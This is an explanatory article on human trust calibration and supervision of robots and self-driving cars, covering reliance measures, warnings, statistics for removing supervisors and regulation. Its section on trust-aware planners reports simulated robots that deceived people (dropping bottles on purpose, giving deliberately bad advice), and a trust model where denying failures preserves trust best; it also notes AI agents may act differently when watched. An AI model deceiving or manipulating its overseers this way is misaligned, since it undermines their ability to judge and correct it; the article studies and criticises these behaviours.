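- *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the right part of the machine at the right time. A supervisor with high functional specificity trusts the robot at doors but not at crosswalks. With high temporal specificity, they trust it less when it starts to rain.

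### Why average trust is a poor target

Suppose a machine makes 100 decisions and gets 10 wrong. Ana accepts 90 of the decisions, chosen at random. Ben looks for signs of trouble and rejects 8 of the 10 wrong decisions and 5 of the 90 correct ones.

| | Ana (average) | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 90 | 87 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 90 | 9 | 5 |
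| Wrong answers accepted | 9 | 2 |

Ana accepts 90% of the answers from a machine that is right 90% of the time, so her overall trust matches its accuracy. But she catches only one error on average. Ben looks slightly too suspicious overall, but he trusts the machine where trust is warranted.

If Ana and Ben redo the answers they reject and get 80% of them right, Ana ends up with 11 errors and Ben with between four and five. Accepting every answer would leave 10 errors, so Ana's checking makes the results worse.

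People who trust machines more in general don't necessarily miss more errors. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of an automatic system's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. This is only one experiment, and they call the result unexpected, but it is a reason not to choose supervisors by how suspicious they are of machines.

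*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), which concerns AI that explains its answers, argues that designers should help people recognise when the AI is reliable and when it isn't, instead of raising or lowering their average trust. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers often measure both trust calibration and appropriate reliance by counting how many times people follow a machine's predictions. This measure would not show the difference between Ana and Ben, whose counts would be 90 and 87. A questionnaire might not show it either, because Ana could sincerely report that her trust is about right.

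It is more informative to report both the share of wrong answers that people reject and the share of correct answers they reject. Ana rejects 10% of each, while Ben rejects 80% of wrong answers and about 6% of correct ones. Calculating these rates requires knowing which answers were wrong. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* makes the similar point that researchers can't assess calibration directly without independent evidence of how the system performs.

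### Showing the machine's confidence

Showing a confidence value for each of the machine's decisions might help Ana choose which ones to check. McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft in flight. According to *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference*, pilots who saw updated confidence values made more accurate decisions than those who saw one overall reliability figure.

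Better-calibrated trust doesn't always lead to better decisions. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) reports that when Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed people an AI system's confidence in each case, trust calibration improved but performance didn't.

Showing a person how confident the robot is may not help if the person can't judge the situation any better. A remote worker may see at once that a shape in the road is a plastic bag, so it helps to know that the robot can't identify it. But if fog blocks the camera, the worker can't identify it either. The confidence figure also has to be accurate, and machines are often overconfident unless engineers correct for it.

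### Explanations and prompts to think first

Explanations can lead people to rely too much on a machine, even though seeing its reasons could help them spot the bad ones. In experiments published in 2021, Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answers, whether right or wrong, perhaps because a plausible reason is easier to read than to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also cites studies in which explanations were ineffective or even increased overreliance.

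Telling people what a machine tends to get wrong may be more useful. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites evidence that feedback about a system's limits and errors helps people avoid relying on it too much or too little. But Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2003 that knowing why an aid might err could increase people's reliance on it even when that trust was undeserved. For example, someone who is told that a robot sometimes mistakes shadows for people can come to excuse all its errors that way.

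Another approach makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI system's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were just shown suggestions and explanations. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

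A delivery robot waiting at the kerb could prompt the remote worker to mark any hazards in the video before seeing the robot's assessment. This takes time, so it suits a few risky approvals better than hundreds of routine ones, and it doesn't suit an emergency handover.

### Warning people when they rely too much

People often ignore information that is always on the screen. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested warnings that appear only when someone relies on a machine at the wrong time. Participants flew a simulated drone over a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road or check a picture themselves.

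In good weather, the drone was right 90% of the time. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and its accuracy fell to 50%, while people who checked the pictures were right about 86% of the time. An indicator showed the drone's reliability throughout. In four of the five groups, participants who kept choosing the automatic inspection in the storm also got a cue.

| Cue | Checked by hand, good weather | Checked by hand, storm | Correct overall, storm |
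|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had by far the largest effect. Without a cue, people hardly changed what they did, even though they could hear the thunder and see the indicator drop. The groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, but the gap between 60% and 72% is about what the extra manual checks would produce. People who got the written message were significantly better at telling potholes from intact road than people who got no cue.

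The analysis covered 116 people and left out another 78 who steered the drone off the route and ran out of time. The study tested only overtrust. The message was also close to an instruction, so some people may have followed it without changing their view of the drone.

A bigger limitation is that the software has to detect when a person would do better than the machine. Okamura and Yamada knew when this was the case because they set the weather in their experiment. A delivery robot that can't detect poor visibility would show no warning at a blind bend, and one that can detect it could request help instead of showing a warning.

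### False alarms

Warnings lose their value if most of them are false. Suppose a delivery robot's alarm detects 95% of dangerous crossings and also goes off at 5% of safe ones. If one crossing in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 100,000 crossings the robot raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. Only about one alarm in 54 is real, even though the alarm is wrong at only 5% of crossings. Supervisors may then respond slowly or not at all, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*.

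An alarm that often misses dangers gives people a reason to keep checking when it is silent, while one that often goes off for nothing gives them a reason to ignore it. In a 2007 experiment, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms made people respond less to the alarm and also rely less on its silence.

But a high rate of false alarms doesn't always produce the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 495 warnings of possible collisions in US air traffic control, 45% of which were false. They found no evidence that controllers at centres with more false warnings ignored true ones or responded to them later. Controllers could follow the aircraft themselves and often acted before the warning came.

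Attaching a short video clip to each alarm could give a remote supervisor some of the same advantage, because the supervisor could dismiss a false alarm at a glance. Engineers could also make the detector less sensitive, but it would then miss more dangerous crossings.

### Following a robot in an emergency

Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether a robot's poor performance would stop people from following it in an emergency. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), a robot guided 26 people to a room, and half of them saw it perform poorly on the way. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway people had used to enter, and all 26 followed it.

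Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports on 42 volunteers, mostly students, across its main experiment and smaller follow-up tests. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. Some people followed it even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Only obvious errors during the emergency made people question the robot, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

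The experiment measured reliance, and people can follow a robot without trusting it. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers considered whether participants followed the robot because they knew they were in no danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Wagner's slides in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* report that participants rated the emergency low for realism and that few noticed the exit sign.

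In earlier virtual tests, people didn't follow a robot that had made mistakes. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in real danger may increase trust. The low realism scores count against that explanation, and the robot's physical presence may have mattered more. The study is good evidence that people may follow a robot minutes after seeing it fail, but weak evidence about why they do so.

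A robot that may be lost or broken should stop giving directions, because people may keep following it despite its poor record. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) goes further, citing overtrust as one reason for robots to keep out of the way in an evacuation instead of guiding people.

### Repairing trust after an error

If people lose trust in a machine that is still useful, its designers may want to restore that trust. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, tested apologies, promises and additional reasons to trust a robot in a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants. Apologies and promises worked if the robot made them when it next needed the person's trust, but not if it made them immediately after the mistake.

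A reason such as "The other exit is blocked" gives people information they can use. An apology may not, because a robot can apologize and still have the same fault. If the apology restores people's trust anyway, their trust matches what the robot can do less closely than before.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) shows that trust can be a misleading measure of success. Its model gives the probability that a person's trust stays high, or recovers if it is low, after different events.

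| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, then a denial | 0.88 | 0.00 |

Denial preserved high trust best, because people blamed something else for the failure. If the model holds for repeated failures, a robot that denied three failures in a row would have a 68% chance of keeping a person's high trust, compared with 41% if it explained them. A company that judged its messages only by how well they preserved high trust would choose denial. Successful deliveries did more than either message to restore trust when it was low, and they are also evidence that the robot works.

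### Robots that plan around trust

A robot can take a person's trust into account when it plans. The robot can't observe trust directly, so it estimates trust from what the person does. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes such a planner, built for a robot arm that clears a table while a person watches and can step in.

The team scores 3 points if the arm moves a wine glass safely and loses 9 if the arm drops it. If the person steps in, the score is 0. Letting the arm move the glass is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 75%. For a can of fish, which gains the team 2 points or loses it 4, the cut-off is 67%. Dropping a plastic bottle loses no points, so even a person who doubts the arm can let it try.

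A planner that accounts for people's trust moves the bottles first, to build trust, and leaves the glass until last. A planner that ignored trust started with the glass, and people stopped it more often. In a test with 20 people and a real arm that always succeeded, planning around trust reduced interventions on the glass by 71% and eliminated them on the can. An online test with 201 people also found fewer interventions. Having fewer interventions made the team more efficient because the arm was able to move the glass.

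Chen and colleagues then simulated an arm that drops the glass 90% of the time, so the person should step in. When the simulated person seemed too trusting, the planner made the arm drop bottles on purpose so that the person would be more likely to intervene at the glass. This planner scored −1.36 on average, compared with −1.65 for one that tried to maximize trust. The test had no human participants.

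Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that advises a person whether to wear protective gear before entering a building. They compared two assumptions about how people with low trust respond to advice. If the robot assumed that these people would ignore its advice and decide for themselves, it tried to earn their trust. If it assumed that they would do the opposite of its advice, it gave them bad advice, so they did the right thing and continued to distrust it.

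A bonus for gaining trust mostly removed this behaviour, though it persisted when few interactions were left. When the robot was accurate and the person did the opposite of any advice they distrusted, the bonus barely lowered the score if trust started high. If trust started low, the score fell from −768 to −833.

### Does managing trust mean manipulating it?

One objection to machines that plan around trust is that they treat a person's judgement as something to control. The planners used deception because it improved the score, although nobody had programmed them to deceive. A company would also have a commercial reason to define the score badly, since supervision costs less when supervisors intervene less.

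Defenders can reply that a machine should change the evidence it shows people, not try to influence their feelings directly. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* describes trust as appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. This suggests testing a signal by asking whether it would still appear if the machine were worse. An accurate confidence display passes this test, but a friendly voice fails because an incompetent robot can have one too. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that designers can make a system seem warm and confident regardless of its competence.

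The deliberate bottle drops fail the test because they give a false impression of how well the arm handles bottles, even though they prompt the person to protect the glass. The arm couldn't speak, but a light or a printed notice could have warned the person about the glass without deceiving them.

Even true evidence can mislead people. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* notes that someone can change another person's decisions by choosing which facts to disclose. When the arm moves the bottles first, people see real successes, but these don't prove that it can handle glass. The same order would encourage people to trust a worse arm just before it broke something. The reply must therefore also require that the evidence be representative of the task the person is about to delegate, which for the glass means the arm's record with glasses, including its failures.

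Deception can also damage trust in machines that don't deceive people. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) studied external vehicle displays that communicate with other road users. People who learned that the display might deceive them trusted it less, whether or not it did.

### When an update changes the machine

Ben catches errors because he has learned when the machine goes wrong. Suppose most of its errors happen on rainy nights. An update fixes all 10 errors but introduces six new ones in bright sunlight. The machine is now right 94% of the time, but if Ben doesn't check it in sunlight, six errors get through, up from two before the update. He also keeps rejecting correct answers on rainy nights.

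Bansal and colleagues found in 2019 that a more accurate version of a machine can make the person and machine perform worse as a team. They measure an update's *compatibility* by the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right. In this example, that is 84 out of 90, or 93%. An update that fixed four of the old errors and added none would be just as accurate but have a compatibility of 100%, and Ben would let through no more than two errors. Engineers can penalize new errors during training, though this sometimes lowers overall accuracy.

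People can't rely on experience to notice such changes if the machine rarely fails. If an update doubles a robot's failure rate from one in 1,000 tasks to one in 500, a supervisor who watches the next 500 tasks has a 37% chance of seeing no failures. During the storm in Okamura and Yamada's study, people who got no cue barely reacted to a far larger drop in reliability.

People can also keep distrusting a robot after the reason for their distrust is gone. Okamura and Yamada point out that people need new evidence to adjust their trust, but may not get any unless they change their behaviour first. A supervisor who always steers the robot through doors by hand won't find out that an update has fixed its problem with doors. While the supervisor steers, the company could show them what the robot would have done.

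The company should pool failure reports from the whole fleet and tell supervisors which situations the robot handles better or worse after an update. If an update changes how the robot crosses roads, the company could temporarily go back to requiring approval for each crossing. That would protect people from new errors and give supervisors time to relearn when to trust the robot.

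## How much evidence justifies less supervision?

Suppose supervisors have approved 1,000 road crossings by the campus delivery robot, and none has led to a collision. The company wants to stop requiring approval. To decide whether it should, it needs to know how high the risk of a collision could still be, given this record.

### What a clean record proves

If the robot has a probability p of a collision at each crossing, the chance of n clean crossings in a row is (1 − p)^n. For small p, this is close to e^(−pn). Statisticians usually look for the value of p that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

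e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate after 1,000 crossings without a collision is 3 in 1,000, or one in 333. At that rate, a robot that makes 20 crossings a day would have a collision every 17 days on average, but would still have a 5% chance of completing 1,000 crossings without one.

The bound means that a robot with a risk above one in 333 would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so well. That doesn't make it 95% likely that this robot's risk is below one in 333. To work out that probability, the company also has to say how likely such a low risk seemed before the first crossing.

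Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, did the same calculation for cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car has to cover

2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. NHTSA (2026) estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which gives 272 million miles. Its estimate for the first quarter of 2026, in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026), is 0.99, which gives 303 million. As human drivers get safer, the test gets longer.

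Cars that are safer than the average driver also often fail this test. A car as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If one death occurs, the distance needed to support the same claim rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

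Less serious harm is much easier to study. At a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about four million injury-free miles. But a car could be good at avoiding minor collisions and still have a rare fault that kills people.

### Adding what engineers already know

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers learned before the car went on the road, such as the results of simulations and track tests. A Bayesian calculation can include this evidence in the *prior*, the probability given to each possible failure rate before road driving begins. But nobody can justify a complete prior. Engineers often choose a mathematically convenient curve, and the result may then depend on details of the curve that they have no evidence for.

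*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less. Engineers state one claim they can defend, such as a 90% probability that the car has no design fault that could cause an accident. The calculation then uses the worst case for the remaining 10%.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, use this to decide how fast a fleet can grow. Let P be the prior probability that the car has no dangerous fault, and let k be the planned future driving as a multiple of the driving so far. Let x be the chance that a faulty car would have had a clean record until now. The probability of no accident in the planned driving is at least the lowest value, for any x from 0 to 1, of

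[P + (1 − P) · x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P) · x]

The denominator is the chance of a clean record so far, and the numerator is the chance that the record is clean and stays clean. With P at 0.9 and k at 5, the fraction is lowest, at 94%, when x is about 0.7. The worst case is a fault that had a 70% chance of causing no accident so far, but has only a 17% chance of causing none over five times as much further driving. A more frequent fault would probably have caused an accident already, and a rarer one is less likely to cause one soon.

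### One stage of a rollout

In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company wants at least a 90% chance of no accidents in the next stage of testing. Each car drives 10,000 km a month. From earlier tests, the company is 80% confident that the car would have at most one accident per 100 million km. A car at that limit is close enough to fault-free for a short trial, because it would have only a 1% chance of an accident in its first million kilometres.

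With this prior, the company can plan for three times as much driving as it has completed without an accident.

| Month | Cars | Clean car-months by the end of the month | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the company then stays at nine cars, 39 car-months last for about 4.3 months, and the allowance keeps growing as long as there are no accidents.

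The rule can't justify the first month, because there is no earlier driving to learn from. The guaranteed chance of avoiding an accident is then only the 80% given by the prior, so the company needs some other protection, such as a safety driver.

How far ahead the company can plan depends heavily on the prior. This table gives the value of P needed for three levels of confidence.

| Future driving as a multiple of past driving | For 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
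|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

A company's driving record adds almost no confidence if the company wants to drive 100 times as far as it already has, because it must start out about as confident as it wants to end up. If it plans to add only 20% to the distance it has already driven, it can start out with far more doubt.

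A growing fleet also uses up its allowance sooner. With k at 5, a fleet of constant size can run for another five years after a clean year, but one that adds cars at a steady rate can run for only about 1.45 more. In another example, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten each month, and the time it can look ahead drops to ten months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, that time never falls below 15.4 months.

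### Where does the prior come from?

Priors can be badly wrong even after expensive checks on a system. Bishop and colleagues mention that early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Strigini (2025) shows in a talk how much a small doubt matters. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the risk of a mishap is one in ten million per mission, but it could be one in 100 if they are wrong. The overall risk is then

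0.9 × 0.0000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

The overall risk is one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the 10% doubt. Improving the claimed figure to one in a billion would barely reduce it. The company would do better to look for evidence about what happens if its main claim is false. If a separate braking system limited the risk to one in 10,000 in that case, the overall risk would fall to about one in 100,000.

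A strong prior shortens the road test. According to Bishop and colleagues, 69 million miles without a death could replace 275 million if engineers were already 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than the target. But few engineers could defend that belief about a system based on machine learning. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, suggest adding simpler safety subsystems that engineers can check by conventional methods. This works best for simple hazards, because a monitor that brakes for a fixed obstacle is easier to verify than one that judges whether a cyclist is about to turn.

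Bishop and colleagues think their method could be used throughout the working life of a machine with a narrow job in a controlled place, such as a truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for the early stages. Under their method, a single accident removes all the confidence built up so far. That is reasonable after 100,000 km but not after a billion, by which point even a very safe fleet will have had some accidents.

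### Supervisors hide failures

Suppose the delivery robot makes 20,000 supervised crossings with no collisions and 40 overrides. The rule of three gives an upper bound of one collision in about 6,700 crossings, but this bound applies to the robot and supervisor together, and the company is about to remove the supervisor.

It therefore has to estimate how many of the 40 overrides prevented a collision. Engineers usually replay each one in simulation to see what the robot would have done without help. If 2% would have ended in a collision, the robot alone would have one collision per 25,000 crossings. At 20%, the rate would be one per 2,500, well above the bound from the clean record. The result may depend on whether the simulated van brakes when the robot rolls in front of it, which engineers have to guess.

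People can also cause failures. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin while remote staff were driving. In July 2025, a remote operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence after the safety monitor on board had asked for help. In January 2026, a remotely driven car hit a barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. These crashes are evidence about Tesla's service but not about how its software drives.

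The calculation also depends on the machine behaving the same whether or not somebody is watching, which is a safe assumption for a delivery robot but not for every AI agent.

### Disengagement counts

A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to manual driving during a test, whether the car or the driver starts it. For years, California collected disengagement counts from companies testing there, and journalists used the counts to rank them. But a company that tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure will report far more disengagements than one that tells them to wait for clear danger, even if the cars are identical. Easier routes or tired drivers also lower the count, as they do with any intervention rate.

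Zhao and colleagues show how to extrapolate a company's disengagement trend with models that software engineers use to predict how failures become rarer as developers fix faults. This could help a company plan how many test drivers it will need next year. But it has a serious weakness as a basis for removing those drivers, because their habits affect the trend. If drivers intervene less because they have come to trust the car, the model will predict that disengagements keep falling even if the software has stopped improving.

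Disengagements are more useful when engineers examine them individually. A takeover just before a junction, for example, may reveal a fault that they can reproduce and fix. They can then test the new software at the same junction.

### New software and new places

Bishop and colleagues' calculation assumes that the car and its use stay the same. They warn, for example, against using summer driving to predict safety in winter. This assumption is least reliable early on, when the company has the least evidence, because a single test car can't sample all the regions where a future fleet will drive.

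If a company can show that a software update made its car no less safe, it can count the earlier driving as if the new version had done it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much earlier evidence counts after a move to new conditions. In its example, a vehicle must fail in no more than one scenario in 1,000. The assessor starts with 80% confidence in the vehicle and is 90% sure that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones.

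After 200 clean scenarios in the new conditions, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%. After that, more evidence from the old conditions barely helps, because the remaining doubt is whether the two sets of conditions are comparable. This is a favourable case, since difficult scenarios are less common in the new conditions (9%) than in the old ones (14%).

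A year of clean crossings on one campus is a reason to shorten the delivery robot's initial period of approvals on the next campus, but not to skip it, especially if the next campus has a blind bend and the first had none.

### Near misses

Companies can learn faster from events that are more common than crashes, such as near misses and disengagements. Safety researchers call these events *leading indicators* because they may show a problem before anybody gets hurt, and they call crashes and injuries *lagging indicators*.

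If the robot has 200 near misses for every collision, 50 near misses in 100,000 crossings suggest about one collision in 400,000. The company could learn this within weeks, whereas under the rule of three it would need 1.2 million clean crossings to support the same figure. But the estimate depends on the ratio of 200 to one, which comes from past collisions and may change. An update that makes the robot brake earlier for cars might halve its near misses without affecting the failures most likely to kill someone.

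Some dangerous failures also don't show up as near misses in the robot's own records. If the robot can't detect a wheelchair at dusk, it won't log that it almost hit one. The company needs independent recordings, such as video from the crosswalk, to find these cases.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven far enough to compare its crash rates directly with those of human drivers. In September 2026, it published results for more than 270 million miles with no driver in the car, up to the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It reported 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Injury crashes were 93% lower for those involving pedestrians and 86% lower for those involving cyclists.

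These figures include crashes that other drivers caused, so they depend less on judgements about blame and reflect how well the car avoids other people's mistakes. The human figure is an average crash rate for the areas where Waymo operates, multiplied by the distance its cars drove. Waymo says these benchmarks cover surface streets, and it updates the comparison as companies file crash reports with NHTSA.

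Waymo says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,025. Its data to March 2026 show 47 fewer serious-injury crashes, a 94% reduction, or about three instead of 50. If Waymo's true crash rate were even half the human rate, there would be almost no chance of seeing so few crashes. Luck can't explain the difference, so any doubt about the result has to be about whether the comparison with human drivers is sound.

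Any error is most likely to be in the human benchmark, because people don't report every crash and researchers have to estimate the missing ones. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that about a quarter of injuries go unreported. An error of that size matters, but the benchmark for injury crashes would have to be more than five times too high to cancel out an 82% reduction.

Most of the research comes from Waymo itself. Waymo's Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) compared an earlier 7.14 million miles with human benchmarks, when the cars had been in about three injury crashes. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a later study of 56 million miles, which found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, passed peer review. According to Quartz (2026), the research also includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which has its own reasons to want accurate figures. Peer reviewers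 can check the method, but they usually have to accept the company's mileage data.

According to Quartz, analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. The results can't show how the cars would do on a rural road in snow. They also leave out harm other than crashes, such as the delay to an ambulance when cars stalled during the San Francisco blackout.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the 2025 national rate, 270 million miles would involve about three deaths, so Waymo has now driven roughly the distance the rule of three requires. But the rule applies only when there have been no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. Waymo also changed the fleet's software many times over those miles.

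Despite this record, Waymo is still cautious with new cities and vehicles. In its four newest cities, it planned to carry employees in driverless cars before opening the service to the public. It began testing a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board, even though its other cars had long driven without one.

### Tesla removes its monitors

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. According to Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Tesla's reports to NHTSA list nine crashes from July to November, over roughly 500,000 miles, or about one every 55,000 miles. Jacobs compares this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or about one every 200,000 miles after allowing for unreported crashes.

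The comparison is rough because Tesla's nine crashes include hitting an animal and bumping into something in a car park, incidents a human driver might never report. Tesla also redacted much of its reports at first, so outsiders couldn't judge what had gone wrong. Still, the cars crashed at this rate with a monitor in every one, which doesn't clearly justify removing the monitors.

In early 2026, Tesla began offering some rides in Austin with no supervisor in the car. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* mentions claims, not officially confirmed, that the monitors were following in other cars. In March, Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut* cited an outside tracker that had counted at most eight unsupervised cars, four of which nobody had seen for 30 days. Tesla had 37 robotaxis in Austin in total.

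Starting with a few cars in one city, as Bishop and colleagues would recommend, limits the harm a wrong decision can do, but a small fleet produces little evidence. In July, Tesla's head of AI said the company had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the rule of three, this shows only that the rate is below one notable incident per 127,000 miles. On Jacobs's figures, an average human driver would have a 47% chance of covering 380,000 miles without a police-reported crash. "Notable" is Tesla's own category, so the claim can't be compared directly with Waymo's injury counts.

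In September, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that NHTSA said a day later that it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout. The Cybercab is a new vehicle, so Tesla has to show that the Model Y's record applies to it. The decision to remove the safety driver is also harder to reverse in the Cybercab, because a safety driver would have no wheel to steer with.

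### Safety cases

Since mileage alone can't justify removing supervision in the early stages, companies and regulators increasingly use a *safety case*, the documented argument that the new UN rules also require. It breaks a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

The main claim for the delivery robot might be that it can use 40 listed crosswalks in daylight without approval. To support this, the company would have to show that the robot detects vehicles early enough, that it stays on the kerb if a sensor fails, and that a remote worker can stop it. The company might cite track tests for the first claim and deliberate sensor failures for the second. A reviewer can then look for gaps. If one of the 40 crosswalks is on a blind bend, tests on an open track don't show that the robot would detect a car there in time.

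Regulators in different industries want different amounts of statistical evidence. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation regulators accept proof that software developers followed high-quality practices, while the UK's nuclear regulator asks for two separate arguments, one about how well the developers built the system and one from independent checks, including statistical testing. The nuclear approach suits robots better, because good practice is less settled in machine learning than in aircraft software, and a mistake is less likely to undermine two separate arguments than one.

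In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner argue that only large-scale use can remove uncertainty about a self-driving car's safety, but that this uncertainty makes large-scale use hard to justify. They would allow a car on the road if its expected safety is acceptable and the company also has sound engineering, a good safety culture and a way to learn from what happens after deployment. The safety standard UL 4600 similarly requires companies to keep updating the safety case with evidence from the road.

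The usual objection is that the company writes its own case and chooses the evidence. A long document can look convincing because nobody outside the company has the data to challenge it. Reviewers therefore need to see failures as well as successes, and the company should state in advance which results would prove its case wrong.

### Who gives permission in California?

California gives companies permission to operate autonomous vehicles in stages. Companies test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then can they apply to deploy their vehicles. Under rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, they must complete 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026). A California State Assembly background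 paper (2026) calls the rules the most significant update since the DMV first allowed driverless testing in 2018.

These distances can't establish that a vehicle is safe. If an average driver has one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, they would have a 90% chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. The requirement can screen out a car that crashes every few thousand miles, and it gives engineers time to find common faults. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) explains that the new rules also require a safety case, which has to provide the rest of the argument. A company that wants to run robotaxis must separately satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission.

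The new rules also give the DMV more ways to restrict a company's operations. Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks* reports that since July 2026, police have been able to issue notices to companies for traffic violations. Companies must tell the DMV about each notice within 72 hours, or 24 hours for serious cases. If violations are serious or keep happening, the DMV can limit a company's fleet or routes, or suspend or revoke its permit.

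### How Cruise lost its permits

The case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows how quickly a regulator may need to act. In August 2023, the utilities commission let Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and it agreed.

On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is a sensible fallback after most crashes, but here it made her injuries worse.

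The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise hadn't initially shown it the video of the car dragging the woman, but Cruise disputed this. Cruise later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. It never restarted its driverless taxi service, and General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

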